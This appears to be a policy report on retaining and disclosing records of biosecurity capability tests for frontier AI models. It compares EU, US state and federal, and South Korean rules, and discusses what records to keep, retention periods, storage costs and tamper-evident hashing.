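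Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The article doesn't name biological weapons, but Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those to consider. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals do not create duties of their own. A provider that never tested for biological risk would still struggle to argue that it had assessed the systemic risks of a highly capable model.

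The Act also requires providers to document their tests. Under Article 53, they must prepare technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria and metrics. Where relevant, providers must also describe their red-teaming arrangements. A European official could therefore demand the refusal rule in the 60-question test as part of the method, but the RAISE Act gives New York officials no express right to see it. Annex XI does not clearly require providers to keep every model answer.

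Part of the ten-year retention requirement is also binding. Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. An American developer with no EU establishment therefore can't avoid this duty by keeping all its files in the United States.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Act's timetable allowed the Commission to enforce them from 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

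The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains in more detail how a provider can meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess every model it covers for four named risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.

A signatory also sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market, although the code allows a short delay in some cases. The report, which is separate from the public system card, explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, describes the evaluations and includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from them. With the samples, an official can see some raw output instead of relying on the score alone, but they might not reveal a rare fault, such as the one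 in OpenAI's retired protein-binding test.

Signatories promise to keep detailed documentation of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and to provide it when the AI Office asks. The promise applies to the provider itself, so it is broader than the Act's ten-year duty, which falls on the representatives of foreign companies.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Under the Act, Meta must still evaluate any of its models that has systemic risk, keep the required documentation, and show by adequate means other than the code that it complies. It is not bound by the code's specific promise to send a model report in a set form at the time of release.

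### South Korea's filing duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also requires some AI companies to report to the government. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose training passes a computing threshold. The implementing decree sets that threshold at 10^26 operations and adds other conditions. The companies responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the Minister of Science and ICT.

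Article 32 resembles the American and European duties in that a developer must report on its risk management without waiting for an incident. It is broader than California's confidential channel because it isn't confined to internal use. But it does not mention biological weapons, require a particular test, or require enough detail to repeat one. A company could perhaps satisfy it with a general account of its risk management, unless the ministry asked for more. The ministry has also said it will not impose fines for at least a year, so it may be some time before anyone can judge how the article works in practice.

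### Biological models below the thresholds

All these laws use computing power as a rough sign of danger. This is practical because developers can estimate the figure before training begins and it excludes most ordinary software. Computing power also tracks capability reasonably well for general-purpose models, but much less well for specialised biological models, because even a fairly small one may be capable, according to Guerra's RAND report.

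Evo 2, a DNA model that the nonprofit Arc Institute released in 2025, shows how large the gap is. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters, and Arc trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb estimates the training computation as six operations for each parameter and each unit of data:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

Evo 2, one of the best-known biological models, was trained with about 45 times less computation than the American and South Korean threshold, and less than a quarter of the European one. It falls below every computing threshold described here, so none of these laws would automatically have required Arc to test the model and file the results. This does not mean that Evo 2 is dangerous. Arc left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, partly for safety.

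Lowering the compute threshold would not be enough by itself to cover DNA models. California and New York cover only foundation models, which must be "designed for generality of output", and a developer could argue that a model that produces only DNA sequences does not qualify. The EU's duties apply only to general-purpose models. The indicative criteria in the Commission's 2025 guidelines are training above 10^23 operations and an ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. A DNA model may meet the first criterion but not the second. The $500 million revenue condition would also exempt most university laboratories and nonprofits from the American duty to summarise risk assessments.

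A general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra remains within the scope of these laws even when someone uses it to design proteins. The gap in coverage is for separate, specialised models, including those that a general-purpose model might call as tools. A developer might report in detail on its general-purpose model while the maker of the specialised tool has no duty to report.

In *AI and biosecurity*, published in Science in 2024, Doni Bloomfield, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues argued that voluntary commitments by biological-model developers were not enough, and that national governments should require by law that advanced biological models be evaluated before release. The evaluations would test whether a model could contribute substantially to a large-scale danger, such as a new or enhanced pathogen able to cause a pandemic. The rules would focus on the models of greatest concern, such as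 those trained with very large computing resources or on especially sensitive biological data.

President Biden's 2023 executive order, now revoked, had already treated biology separately in US policy by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Evo 2 would have exceeded that threshold about 22 times over.

The main objection to wider coverage is that it would burden academic research. Universities and nonprofits build many biological models, often with small teams and no compliance staff, and most of the resulting tools help with ordinary work such as designing medicines or studying inherited disease. A rough calculation suggests that the worry is realistic. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it needs about 69,000 hours to complete 10^23 operations. At $2 to $3 an hour, that costs about $140,000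 to $210,000, which a good research grant could cover. A threshold of 10^23 operations would therefore reach laboratories with far fewer resources than OpenAI.

New York's Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. At a threshold of 10^26 operations, this exemption excludes few developers, because few universities could afford such a large training run. If a rule for biological models used the same exemption with a much lower threshold, it would exclude many of the developers it was meant to cover.

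A trigger based on training data could be narrower, covering a model trained on detailed information about what makes dangerous viruses spread but not a much larger model trained on plant genomes. This fits Bloomfield and colleagues' concern better than one based on computing power alone. It might also cover a group that gave a model like Evo 2 a little further training on sensitive data. However, a regulator would have to define which data count and update the definition as the science changed, while a computing threshold needs only a number.

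The burden also depends on what the law requires. A pandemic-related uplift trial could cost a small laboratory more than the model itself, while keeping existing test files would be far cheaper. Legislators could therefore apply a basic retention duty widely and require new tests only for models trained on sensitive data, but none of the laws described here does this.

### The duties compared

The table describes the law as of early December 2026. "Summary" means a developer's account of its assessment, which need not include the full test record.

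| Law or code | Who it covers | Duty to test for biological risk | Records to keep | What to publish | What an authority receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Large frontier developers (10^26 operations and over $500 million revenue); basic reports from smaller ones | Indirect, through the company's own framework | Redacted information, five years | Framework and summary | Confidential summaries of internal-use risk |
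| New York RAISE Act as signed, now replaced | Developers with over $100 million in training costs | Through a required safety plan | Replicable test details, deployment plus five years | Redacted safety plan | Safety plan, with a fuller version on request |
| New York RAISE Act as amended, from 1 January 2027 | Same groups as California | Indirect, as in California | Redacted information, five years | Framework and summary | Confidential summaries of internal-use risk |
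| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Frontier developers | Reported as similar to California | Independent audits will need evidence | Framework | Incident reports |
| EU AI Act, binding | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Yes, as part of systemic risk, though the articles do not name biology | Technical documentation; ten years for representatives of non-EU providers | No full test report | Documentation on request |
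| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Signatories with such models | Yes, named | Evaluation documentation, at least ten years | Summary where needed | Model report around release; more on request |
| South Korea AI Basic Act, in force | Systems above 10^26 operations that meet further conditions | General risk assessment; biology not named | No replicable test record in Article 32 | No test report in Article 32 | Results of risk management |

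## What the test record must contain and how long to keep it

No law now in force lists the specific files a developer must keep from a biosecurity test. New York's repealed rule required enough detail for an outsider to repeat the procedure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines reproducibility similarly, as the ability to get consistent results from the same data, code, techniques and test conditions. In practice, a qualified tester who has never spoken to the original team should be able to run the test again from the files and get roughly the same score. If the new score differs, the tester will need the original answers to find out why.

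### STREAM's six groups of criteria

STREAM, a proposed reporting standard, is a good starting point, although McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for public reports on question benchmarks, not stored records. They sort its criteria into six groups. They think a report that falls short on any applicable criterion gives outsiders too little information to scrutinise the tests.

Under the criteria on threat relevance, the developer describes the kind of attacker it has in mind, the ability it is measuring and the scores that would count as evidence for or against that ability. It also states whether it chose those scores before or after the test, which discourages it from deciding what a result means after seeing it. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against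 expert-level troubleshooting ability. A higher score would be only weak evidence of that ability, because the test is much easier than real laboratory work.

Under test construction and grading, the developer states the number of questions, the answer format, where the answer key came from and how answers were marked. These details help readers separate faults in the marking from faults in the model. For example, an overly rigid key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong because the model used different units. If another AI model does the marking, the developer should name it, show its instructions and report how often it agreed with human graders. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders gave higher marks to models from their own family.

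The elicitation criteria reduce the risk that a low score caused by poor testing will be taken as evidence that the model lacks an ability. They cover the exact model version, the active safeguards, the prompts, the tools and the limits on time and length. In OpenAI's report on its o1 model, the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests, although testers often assume that a model with fewer safeguards will score higher. The extra training that removes refusals may also damage some of a model's abilities, so a record of only one version can mislead.

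For model performance, McCaslin and colleagues want the average score, the highest score where relevant, a measure of statistical uncertainty, the number of runs and the results under other conditions. In another of their made-up examples, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions. With extra supporting software, longer time limits and the best of five answers to each question, it reaches 63.7%. Reporting only the lower figure would be accurate but misleading.

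Baselines are scores to compare the model's score with, usually from people who took the same test. "Expert" could mean a professor of virology or a chemist with a general interest in biology, so the developer must describe the participants' qualifications, recruitment, time limits, resources and pay. Bored or rushed experts may score badly and make the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and provide another comparison.

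The final group covers how the developer interpreted the results. It includes the developer's conclusion, the tests that mattered most, the results that would have changed that conclusion and any serious disagreement among staff. It also includes how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, because some teams have had only days or even hours. Without this information, an outsider can check the score but not the decision the company based on it.

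### What to keep beyond the public report

The retained record can contain much more than STREAM requires because, unlike a public report, it doesn't have to be short or safe to publish.

The test record should start with every question, including those the developer dropped, and each version of the answer key. STREAM requires only one example question, which shows readers what a test is like but doesn't let them repeat it.

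The developer should also keep every raw output. Signatories to the European Commission's code must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. If a software fault affects 1% of the answers, the chance that five random samples include a faulty one is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. A reviewer would need 299 samples for a 95% chance of finding one, and the developer can supply them only if it has kept them.

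The record should include failed and abandoned runs because they show whether a developer picked its favourite result. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 300 questions correctly. Its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or about 2.9 percentage points. The lowest of ten runs will average roughly 46%, below the model's true level of 50%. A developer with a threshold of 48% could then report only that run and truthfully claim a score below the threshold. Many runs fail for innocent reasons, such as a server crash, and a one-line note is enough to record the reason.

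The record should include the code used to present the questions, collect the answers and calculate the results, because mistakes in it can change the score. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites research that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles in academic fields that require authors to share data and code. A developer's private code, which no outsider has checked, is unlikely to have far fewer errors.

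If people graded the answers, the record must include the grading instructions and each grader's scores, since an average can hide serious disagreement. Scores of 0, 5 and 10 have the same average as three scores of 5.

The last items are the dated decisions and dissenting views. A dated memo can show that the company set its threshold before it saw the score. The Commission's code already calls for signatories to track the key decisions in their risk assessments. But staff may write less frankly if they expect a regulator to read their notes. McCaslin and colleagues' sample text partly addresses this by summarising the objections of three safety team members without naming them, though in a team of eight their colleagues would probably guess who they were.

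Developers should collect all this during the test. The Commission's code warns that information about a serious incident is often scattered, and may have been lost or overwritten by the time anyone notices the incident. The same is probably true of test files, particularly when the engineer who wrote the software has left the company.

### What trials and red-teaming add

An uplift trial measures people as well as a model, so its record needs details that a benchmark's record does not. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed researchers who had run such trials, and recommend reporting how the researchers recruited participants, what they meant by "novice", and how much biology and AI experience the participants had. The record should also include what training in using AI each group received, because many participants make poor use of a model. Some don't realise that they can upload a photograph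 of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong.

The control group is supposed to work without AI, but its members can open a chatbot at home, and ordinary search engines now include AI-written answers. Participants who know each other may also share advice. If half the control group secretly used a chatbot, a finding of no uplift would mean very little, so the developer should keep its monitoring data and a note of every known breach, with participants' names replaced by codes.

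The model can also change during a trial. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, studies often leave out the model version, the prompts and settings, or departures from the original plan. The guidelines recommend fixing the version for the whole trial. They also set a strict statistical standard for new claims of cause and effect, under which chance alone should produce a result at least as extreme no more than once in 200 trials.

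Many existing trials are too small to meet a standard like that. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies with human participants. A 2024 OpenAI study had 100 participants and found at most mild uplift. A 2025 Anthropic laboratory study had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. A 2026 study of 57 novices, done entirely on computers, reported that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate.

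Uplift estimates from written tests, computer analysis and laboratory work measure different things, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing them directly. It recommends separate measurements for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure, and separate results for different kinds of user. A later researcher can compare stages and kinds of user if the developer has kept each participant's results at each stage, but not if it has kept only the final ratio.

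Small trials can still be useful if the record shows what happened. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a study too small for statistically significant results and recommends that future studies concentrate on how uplift happens. Suppose two participants fail the same task, one after following bad advice from the model and the other after ignoring good advice. Both count as failures in the score, but only the first shows a limit of the model. Evaluators need the full conversations and, ideally, screen recordings or an observer's notes to tell the two apart.

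Expert red-teaming may end in an opinion instead of a score, so the record has to show how the experts reached that opinion. It should include their qualifications, their instructions, the hours they spent, the safeguards on the model version they tested, and a record of every session, including unproductive ones. Each expert should write down a judgement before discussing it with the other experts or the developer. The developer should keep that first judgement even if a later one replaces it, because a reviewer may want to know whether the wording became milder and why.

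### An invented record

The table shows a short record for one benchmark, a test about baking. The company, model, test and figures are all invented.

| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Test and purpose | BakeFix 2.1, in which the model explains why a recipe failed. It measures whether the model can give beginners expert-level help |
| Threshold | Average of 60%, set on 4 January 2027, before any run. A result at or above it leads to a trial with people |
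| Questions | All 300, with the answer key. Also 12 dropped questions whose answers the two reviewers disagreed on |
| Model | Heron 3, checkpoint 0117, with the same weights as the planned release. Output filters off |
| Elicitation | Full prompt on file, one attempt per question, limit of 5,000 tokens, no web search |
| Grading | Automated grader, with its version and instructions on file. Three pastry chefs checked 300 answers and agreed with it on 282 |
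| Baseline | 15 professional bakers averaged 60%. Each answered 60 random questions in four hours, with web search but no AI |
| Runs | 12 started between 11 and 14 January. Run 3 crashed after 41 questions. Run 7 had web search on by mistake and scored 66.0%. The other ten count |
| Result | Average 57.2% (1,716 correct answers out of 3,000), lowest run 54.7%, highest 60.3%, 95% confidence interval 52.0% to 62.4% |
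| Refusals | 36, counted as wrong. Without them the average is 57.9% |
| Decision | 22 January: below the threshold, so no trial with people. Approved by the head of evaluations |
| Dissent | One of five reviewers wanted a trial because of run 7 and because the confidence interval includes 60%. The head of evaluations declined because Heron 3 would launch without web search |
| Files | Questions, transcripts, code, grades and memos. Hash lodged with an outside timestamping service on 22 January |

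The public report on this test might contain only one sentence, stating that Heron 3 scored 57.2%, below the professional average of 60%. That sentence would be true, but it would omit the model's 66.0% score with web search and the fact that the bakers were also allowed to search the web.

The record would also be useful after the release. If the company added web search to Heron 3 in 2028, anyone who read the dissent would see that the reason for skipping the trial no longer applied. Run 7 was a single run, so it would justify a new test but not a firm conclusion.

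### When the retention clock starts

A five-year retention period is ambiguous until the law specifies when it begins. Suppose the company releases Heron 3 and its model report in March 2027, then withdraws the model in March 2029. The company would have to keep the records until March 2032 if the rule is five years from the report, until March 2034 if it is the period of deployment plus five years, and until March 2037 if it is ten years from release.

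The choice matters if a problem is discovered years later. Investigators might learn in June 2033 that someone had used Heron 3 in 2028 to plan an attack. Under the shortest rule, the company could have deleted the record more than a year earlier.

A retention period that starts at release is the easiest to administer, because everyone knows the end date from the beginning. It works less well for models that stay in service for a long time. If a model is deployed for more than five years, keeping records until five years after deployment ends means keeping them longer than ten years from release. Under the ten-year rule, a developer could delete the test records while still selling an eleven-year-old model. A legislator could avoid this by requiring developers to keep records until the later of the two dates.

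Retention rules that depend on when a model is withdrawn have to define withdrawal. A company might close a model to new customers but keep it running for existing ones, or sell the same weights under another name, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6. The original tests would still be relevant if OpenAI withdrew only one of those products, so the sensible withdrawal date is when the developer withdraws the last product based on the same weights. A developer that publishes the weights for anyone to download can never fully withdraw the model, so a fixed period from release may be the only workable rule.

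The law could start the retention period when the developer finishes or abandons the tests. If the period started at release, it would never begin for models that are never released to the public. The law also needs an exception for investigations, so that a company can't delete a file on schedule after learning that it may be evidence. Under a similar provision in the European Commission's code, signatories keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later.

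There seems to be no good evidence on how long biosecurity records remain useful. The main argument for keeping them for a long time is that a deleted record can't be recovered. But a store of sensitive questions and answers is a target for thieves for as long as it exists, and the results for an old model may matter little once much stronger models are on sale.

### Storage costs

Text takes up very little space. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks of 300 questions, ten times each, and each answer is 5,000 tokens long. (A token is a short piece of text, about four characters in English.) The total is

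10 × 300 × 10 × 5,000 = 150 million tokens

At four bytes a token, this comes to about 0.6 GB, which fits easily on a phone. If cloud storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, storing it for ten years costs less than $2.

Other tests produce more data. If 50 trial participants each record their screens for 16 hours, at one gigabyte an hour, the recordings take up 800 GB. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks, an extreme case, used more than 700,000 GPU hours. If each GPU had written 1,000 tokens a second throughout, the output would be about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 10 TB. Storing that for ten years at the same price would cost about $24,000. The search itself cost far more, so storage cost is a poor reason to delete test outputs.

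Staff time costs more. If documenting each benchmark properly takes two working days, ten benchmarks take one person four weeks. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit this burden by asking for information that a careful evaluator would already have, and found that a few sentences could satisfy many of their criteria. Developers can also save much of this time by logging runs automatically instead of piecing the record together afterwards.

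### Whether to keep the model

The record of a test is, in one sense, incomplete without the model. Stored answers show only what the model did on one occasion, so they can't be used to find out what it would have done with a better prompt or a harder answer format. SecureBio could show that o3 had improved on o1 in virology only because both models were still available to test again.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 TB. Storing one copy for ten years would cost roughly $4,800 at the price above. Developers often test several versions, including one without safeguards, and each may need its own copy. The developer must keep the released version while customers are using it, so retaining that copy adds cost only after the developer withdraws the model.

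Running an old model is harder than storing it. The weights alone would fill the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 GB each, and a tester would probably use four servers with eight chips each. At $2 to $3 per chip per hour, that costs $64 to $96 an hour. The tester also needs the original software, which may not work on the hardware of 2035. The answers still won't match word for word, because word selection is partly random and different chips round numbers differently, so the tester can realistically aim only for a similar score over many questions.

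The more serious objection to keeping model weights is security. Weights are valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and the version without safeguards is the most useful for repeating a capability test but also the most dangerous if stolen. A law requiring every developer to keep such versions for a decade would increase the number available to steal.

Keeping weights for a shorter period than documents seems a reasonable compromise. A developer could keep the tested versions, offline and encrypted, until two or three years after withdrawal, and keep the questions, answers and code for the full period. Some companies may keep weights longer. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, although it did not mention the special versions that testers use.

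Outside evaluators often use a model over the internet without access to its weights. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that repeating a study then depends on logs, prompts and technical details such as the version number. If the model could search the web, the evaluator should also save the pages it read, since they may change or disappear.

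### Showing that nobody has changed the record

A reviewer who opens a 2027 file in 2033 will want to know that it hasn't changed. The usual way to check is with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. Changing one letter in a thousand-page transcript would change the hash just as completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

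The developer could still alter a transcript and calculate a new hash, so it needs to deposit the original hash with someone else. A timestamping service can sign the hash and the date without seeing the file. For Heron 3, the company would hash each of the 3,000 answers, then hash the list of those hashes, producing one string that covers the whole set. If a reviewer later asked for 299 random answers, the company could supply those answers and the list, and the reviewer could check that the answers were the originals. Short answers need random characters added before hashing, because otherwise an outsider who saw the list could calculate the hash of "yes" and look for it.

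A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since a certain date, but not that the file was accurate on that date or that the company included every run. If somebody deletes a bad run before lodging the hash, the remaining files will still match their hashes. Deletions are easier to detect if the test software numbers and logs each run at the start, before anyone knows the score. If run 7 were missing, the company would then need to explain why. Logs from the computers that ran the model offer another check, because they show how many jobs the team started.

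Records also change for legitimate reasons, such as when a grader corrects a mistake or a developer discovers that a setting was wrong, as OpenAI did with one of Astra's SecureBio scores. A change log should keep the old entry and give the new one, the reason, the date and the person responsible. Signatories to the Commission's code must attach such a log, with a version number, whenever they update a model report.

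The stored records need protection against theft and loss. A sensible arrangement is to keep encrypted copies in at least two places, log everyone who opens a file, and let the test team add files but not delete them. Someone outside that team should hold the encryption keys and periodically check that the files still open. The company must also keep the test questions out of its training data, because a model trained on the answers will get a meaningless score. Testers often put a unique string of characters in their question files so that engineers can find and exclude them.

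### Record rules in other laboratories

Other regulated sciences have dealt with most of these problems for decades. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, has rules for laboratories that study the safety of chemicals and pesticides. Companies pay for many of these studies and benefit from favorable results, much as AI developers do.

For studies that support an application to make a new chemical, the laboratory must keep raw data, documentation and specimens for at least five years after submitting the results, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. It must keep fragile specimens only while they are still good enough to evaluate. Old AI models pose a somewhat similar problem because their weights, though they do not decay, lose much of their value as evidence once nobody can run them.

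The agency's rules for pesticide studies, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also require an orderly, indexed archive with a named person in charge and entry for authorised staff only. A laboratory may hire a commercial archive. An AI developer could do the same, so that the team whose work the files describe would not have access to them. Section 160.130 of the same rules requires laboratory staff who correct an entry to leave the original readable, give a reason and date the change.

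Section 160.195 sets several retention periods with different starting points and requires companies to keep records for the longest one that applies. If a study supported a pesticide's approval, the company must keep the records for as long as it holds the permit, and for at least five years after submitting the results. If nobody submitted the study, the company must keep them for at least two years after the study finished or stopped. A similar rule for AI would cover both a model with a long commercial life and a test that the developer abandoned.

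Clinical laboratories follow stricter rules on what counts as a complete list of tests. Federal regulations in the eCFR require them to positively identify each specimen and to record when it arrived, what happened to any specimen they rejected, and all testing with its dates. For an AI developer, the equivalent is to record the exact model checkpoint, any questions dropped from the test, and every run, including those that crashed.

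US laboratories may hold select agents, which are dangerous pathogens and toxins, only if they register with the government. The rules on these agents have a different purpose, to prevent theft and misuse, so they focus on who had access to the material. Under 42 CFR 73.17, a laboratory must keep an accurate inventory, record who entered areas containing select agents and when, and explain any discrepancy in writing. It must also control access to these records, be able to verify that they are authentic, and keep them for three years.

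A biosecurity test record needs both kinds of rule because it is evidence for a safety decision and parts of it may be dangerous in the wrong hands. The EPA's approach to pesticide studies suits the questions, answers and decisions, and the select-agent approach suits the log of who has opened them. But if the record is kept for ten years, three years would be too short for the log, because a theft might not be discovered until much later.

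## Choosing who receives the record, and when

A law that requires developers to keep the full record must also specify which officials may see it, and when. Developers could send in every record, or officials could ask for the ones they want. A government agency could run its own tests on the model before release. An independent verifier (an outside organisation licensed or registered under the law) could instead review everything and alert officials only to serious findings.

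### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposed rule

The United States has tried routine reporting once. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to make companies developing the most powerful models report their training activities, how they protected the model weights, and how their models performed in red-team tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct some private production and collect information from industry. Until NIST had written guidance on red-team tests, the reports had to include the results of any tests the company had run on whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

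The order therefore covered biosecurity tests by name. But it called for only the results, not the whole record, and this clause applied only to tests a company had chosen to run.

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had started using these powers. That September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also controls exports, proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to report each quarter any training run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions, including some about red-team results, and they would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau could also have asked for other information about a model's safety and reliability, a category probably broad enough to cover a full test protocol.

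President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the bureau never issued a final rule. A new president can immediately revoke an executive order and any duty that rests on it, which is a good reason to put a lasting duty in a statute.

### What each design would show officials

With routine submission, the government holds the evidence even if a developer later goes bankrupt or loses its files, and officials don't need to know what to ask for. But they would have too much to read. The ten benchmarks in the earlier storage example produced 150 million tokens, or roughly 110 million words. At 250 words a minute, one official would need about 7,500 hours, nearly four years of full-time work, to read the answers for one model, so officials would have to read samples instead. Routine submission would also put every company's most dangerous questions and answers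 in one place, which would be a more attractive target than any single developer's archive.

Inspection on request takes much less work, because officials collect only what they intend to read. The EU's AI Act works this way for technical documentation. But officials need a reason to ask. If they had read only the one-sentence public report on Heron 3, the invented model described earlier, they would have no hint that it scored higher with web search.

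Government testing before release lets officials ask the model new questions as well as read about old ones. It is also the design most likely to delay a product, and it requires biologists, engineers and secure computers to be available whenever a company finishes a model. If five developers each submitted four models a year and each review took 30 days, the agency would average about 1.6 reviews at a time (20 × 30 / 365). The number would sometimes be higher because several companies often release models within weeks of each other.

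Having a verifier report only serious findings is the cheapest option for the government, since the developer usually pays for the review, and it keeps most secrets from officials. But it also gives officials the least information. They never learn about borderline results, so they can't compare them across companies or notice that several models are approaching the same threshold. They also depend on the verifier's judgement of what counts as serious.

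### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed current proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA). The bill combines a verifier with inspection on request. It places the heaviest duties on "very large" frontier developers, defined as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months.

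Each of these companies would have to hire a verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and give it access to the unredacted materials, records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The verifier would then judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Besides reporting emergencies, the verifier would send a full assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The assessment would describe the verifier's methods, the materials it reviewed, any weaknesses it found and any limits on its access. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have to report that within seven days.

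When a verifier decides that a model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines the phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a risk can qualify even if no attack is close. A verifier could perhaps refer a model that already gives dangerous help with a pathogen, even if nobody is known to have misused it. A developer would probably argue for a narrower reading.

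After a referral, the Secretary could temporarily suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the company could ask for a hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

Officials could also ask for the unredacted assessment and its "supporting materials", which the developer and the verifier must both keep for at least five years afterwards. This is the main way the bill lets officials obtain a full biosecurity record. It would work well if the verifier had examined the questions, transcripts and marking rules. But if the verifier had read only a summary of the test, the developer could argue that the transcripts were not supporting materials, so officials had no right to them under this clause.

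Smaller companies would have fewer duties. A "large" frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework. This definition would cover some well-funded start-ups that earn too little to meet the $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York. The text is inconsistent about what officials would see. One clause gives them a redacted copy of the audit, while another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact before publication.

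That second clause also applies to the model reports that developers publish at release. If a company redacted two biology questions from its report, the Under Secretary would still receive them. As in New York, a company could avoid this by never including the questions in the report.

The bill would do little about specialised biological models. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, which the Under Secretary may raise but not lower, so a DNA model like Evo 2 would stay outside the law unless Congress amended it.

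The system would also take time to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable licence. If the department used all 180 days and then issued a licence immediately, the hiring deadline would fall about 18 months after enactment, and the first six-monthly report might not arrive until around two years after enactment.

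Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the independent verification model and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to act before a catastrophe is imminent, such as pushing a company to close a gap in its safeguards. This seems particularly relevant to biology, where tests might show capability rising steadily over several models without any single result that looks like an emergency.

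### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would require government review before release. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. They would do so before the first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version.

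The NSA would have 30 days to examine the model, with a possible 30-day extension. The review would cover whether the model could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks, making it broader than the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409. When Gottheimer announced the bill in September, New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that the NSA would have "full access" to the model.

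Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but they could deploy the model anyway if the government failed to finish the required process on time. This would stop an understaffed agency from blocking a harmless model indefinitely, but it could also allow a dangerous model to be deployed before the agency had finished reviewing it.

The biggest uncertainty for test records is what counts as information about safety tests. It could mean the complete protocol and every transcript, or only a slide deck with the scores. The bill tells the Commerce Department to write regulations in coordination with the NSA and the Defense Department, and those regulations could settle the question. But the NSA would have the model itself, so it could rerun a test if the developer's account seemed to lack detail.

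Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Clearances would matter most for tests that depend on secret intelligence. A private biology laboratory might judge an ordinary uplift trial better than an intelligence agency would.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has privately shown lawmakers its own draft bill. It had not published the draft by early December, so the details come from news reports and lawyers. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each covered developer and its models, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story based on reporting by Politico. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the result.

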